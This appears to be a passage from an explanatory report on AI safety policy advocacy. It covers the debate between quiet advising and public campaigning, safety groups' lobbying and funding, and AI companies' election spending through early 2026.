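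Habryka went further and said the quiet approach had delayed progress. He said that for about five years, people in AI governance had been the loudest in telling others to stay out of the media. He thought policy began to advance only when people ignored that advice and signed public statements. But he admitted that ChatGPT might have caused the change, and OliviaJ doubted that anyone could have spoken so openly before ChatGPT without facing the ridicule people feared.

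The dispute continued into 2026. In February, Alfour argued in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most politicians and members of the public had never heard about the risk of extinction. He thought policy groups worried too much about respectability because they assumed that people had heard the argument and needed persuading. Control AI now had a plan to brief lawmakers directly, and its staff reported meeting more than 140 in Britain.

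Charbel-Raphael (2026), a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety, made the best defence of quiet work that July in *The invisible side of AI governance*. He estimated that the public never saw 70 percent of the center's work, such as private memos to a single official. He had started out with what he called the "bazooka", which meant delivering an urgent message at a meeting whether or not the official wanted it. He later preferred to be a "useful assistant" who helped with whatever the official was working on. After some months the official might ask about the dangers of AI, and by then would trust the answer.

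Charbel-Raphael acknowledged several weaknesses in this method. Advisers who never raise unwelcome subjects become flatterers, and they can lose access to a minister's office after an election. They can also mistake agreement for influence, because officials tend to adopt suggestions they already found acceptable. He was writing mainly about France and said he had no experience in the United States.

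A reader who worked in French AI policy added perhaps the most important objection, that outsiders cannot criticise private advice, so bad advice may never be corrected. RAND's private drafts for President Biden's executive order raised the same problem. Public campaigns can also mislead people, but opponents can reply to them.

Open campaigning also carries a risk, because an argument that frightens people who know little about AI may persuade them less as they learn more. During the 2024 discussion on the EA Forum, one user worried that groups calling for a pause had not tested their arguments on well-informed sceptics. The user cited Senator Todd Young's remark that people grew more comfortable as they learned about AI models.

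### Lobbying and elections

Safety groups began to lobby openly around the time of Politico's first story. The Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist, and Colson's institute was planning to lobby too. The staff Orpheus met had often asked for draft legislation. Another group, the Center for AI Policy, was writing a model bill and had met more than 50 congressional aides, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*.

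In 2024, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm and OpenAI used lobbyists from the same firm, according to an EA Forum commenter, who did not allege any conflict of interest. Lobbying firms often have many clients, but a senator's aide could reasonably have wondered which client's views a lobbyist from the firm was presenting.

The Center for AI Policy later closed. It blamed hiring mistakes and funders who set a very high bar for advocacy and preferred to pay for research. A series of posts on the EA Forum estimated that fewer than 60 people in the United States worked full-time as advocates on AI governance, with about three researchers for every advocate. The posts argued for reversing that ratio, because AI companies' incentives to take risks were already well understood and changing them would take political effort.

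This complaint is almost the opposite of Politico's. The press had described a network with strong influence in Washington, while advocates inside it thought their funders were reluctant to pay for direct political pressure. Both could be partly right. Muehlhauser had said Open Philanthropy mostly funded training and knowledge, which can put many experts near lawmakers without funding a campaign to pass a bill.

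By February 2026 the contest over AI policy had moved into elections, where AI companies and their executives supplied much of the money. Anthropic was funding a campaign group with much less money than Leading the Future, which opposed candidates who supported strict AI rules. The concern of POGO's Tim Stretton about companies buying influence applies more directly to Anthropic's election spending than to Open Philanthropy's grants for fellows, even if Anthropic and the safety groups wanted some of the same laws.
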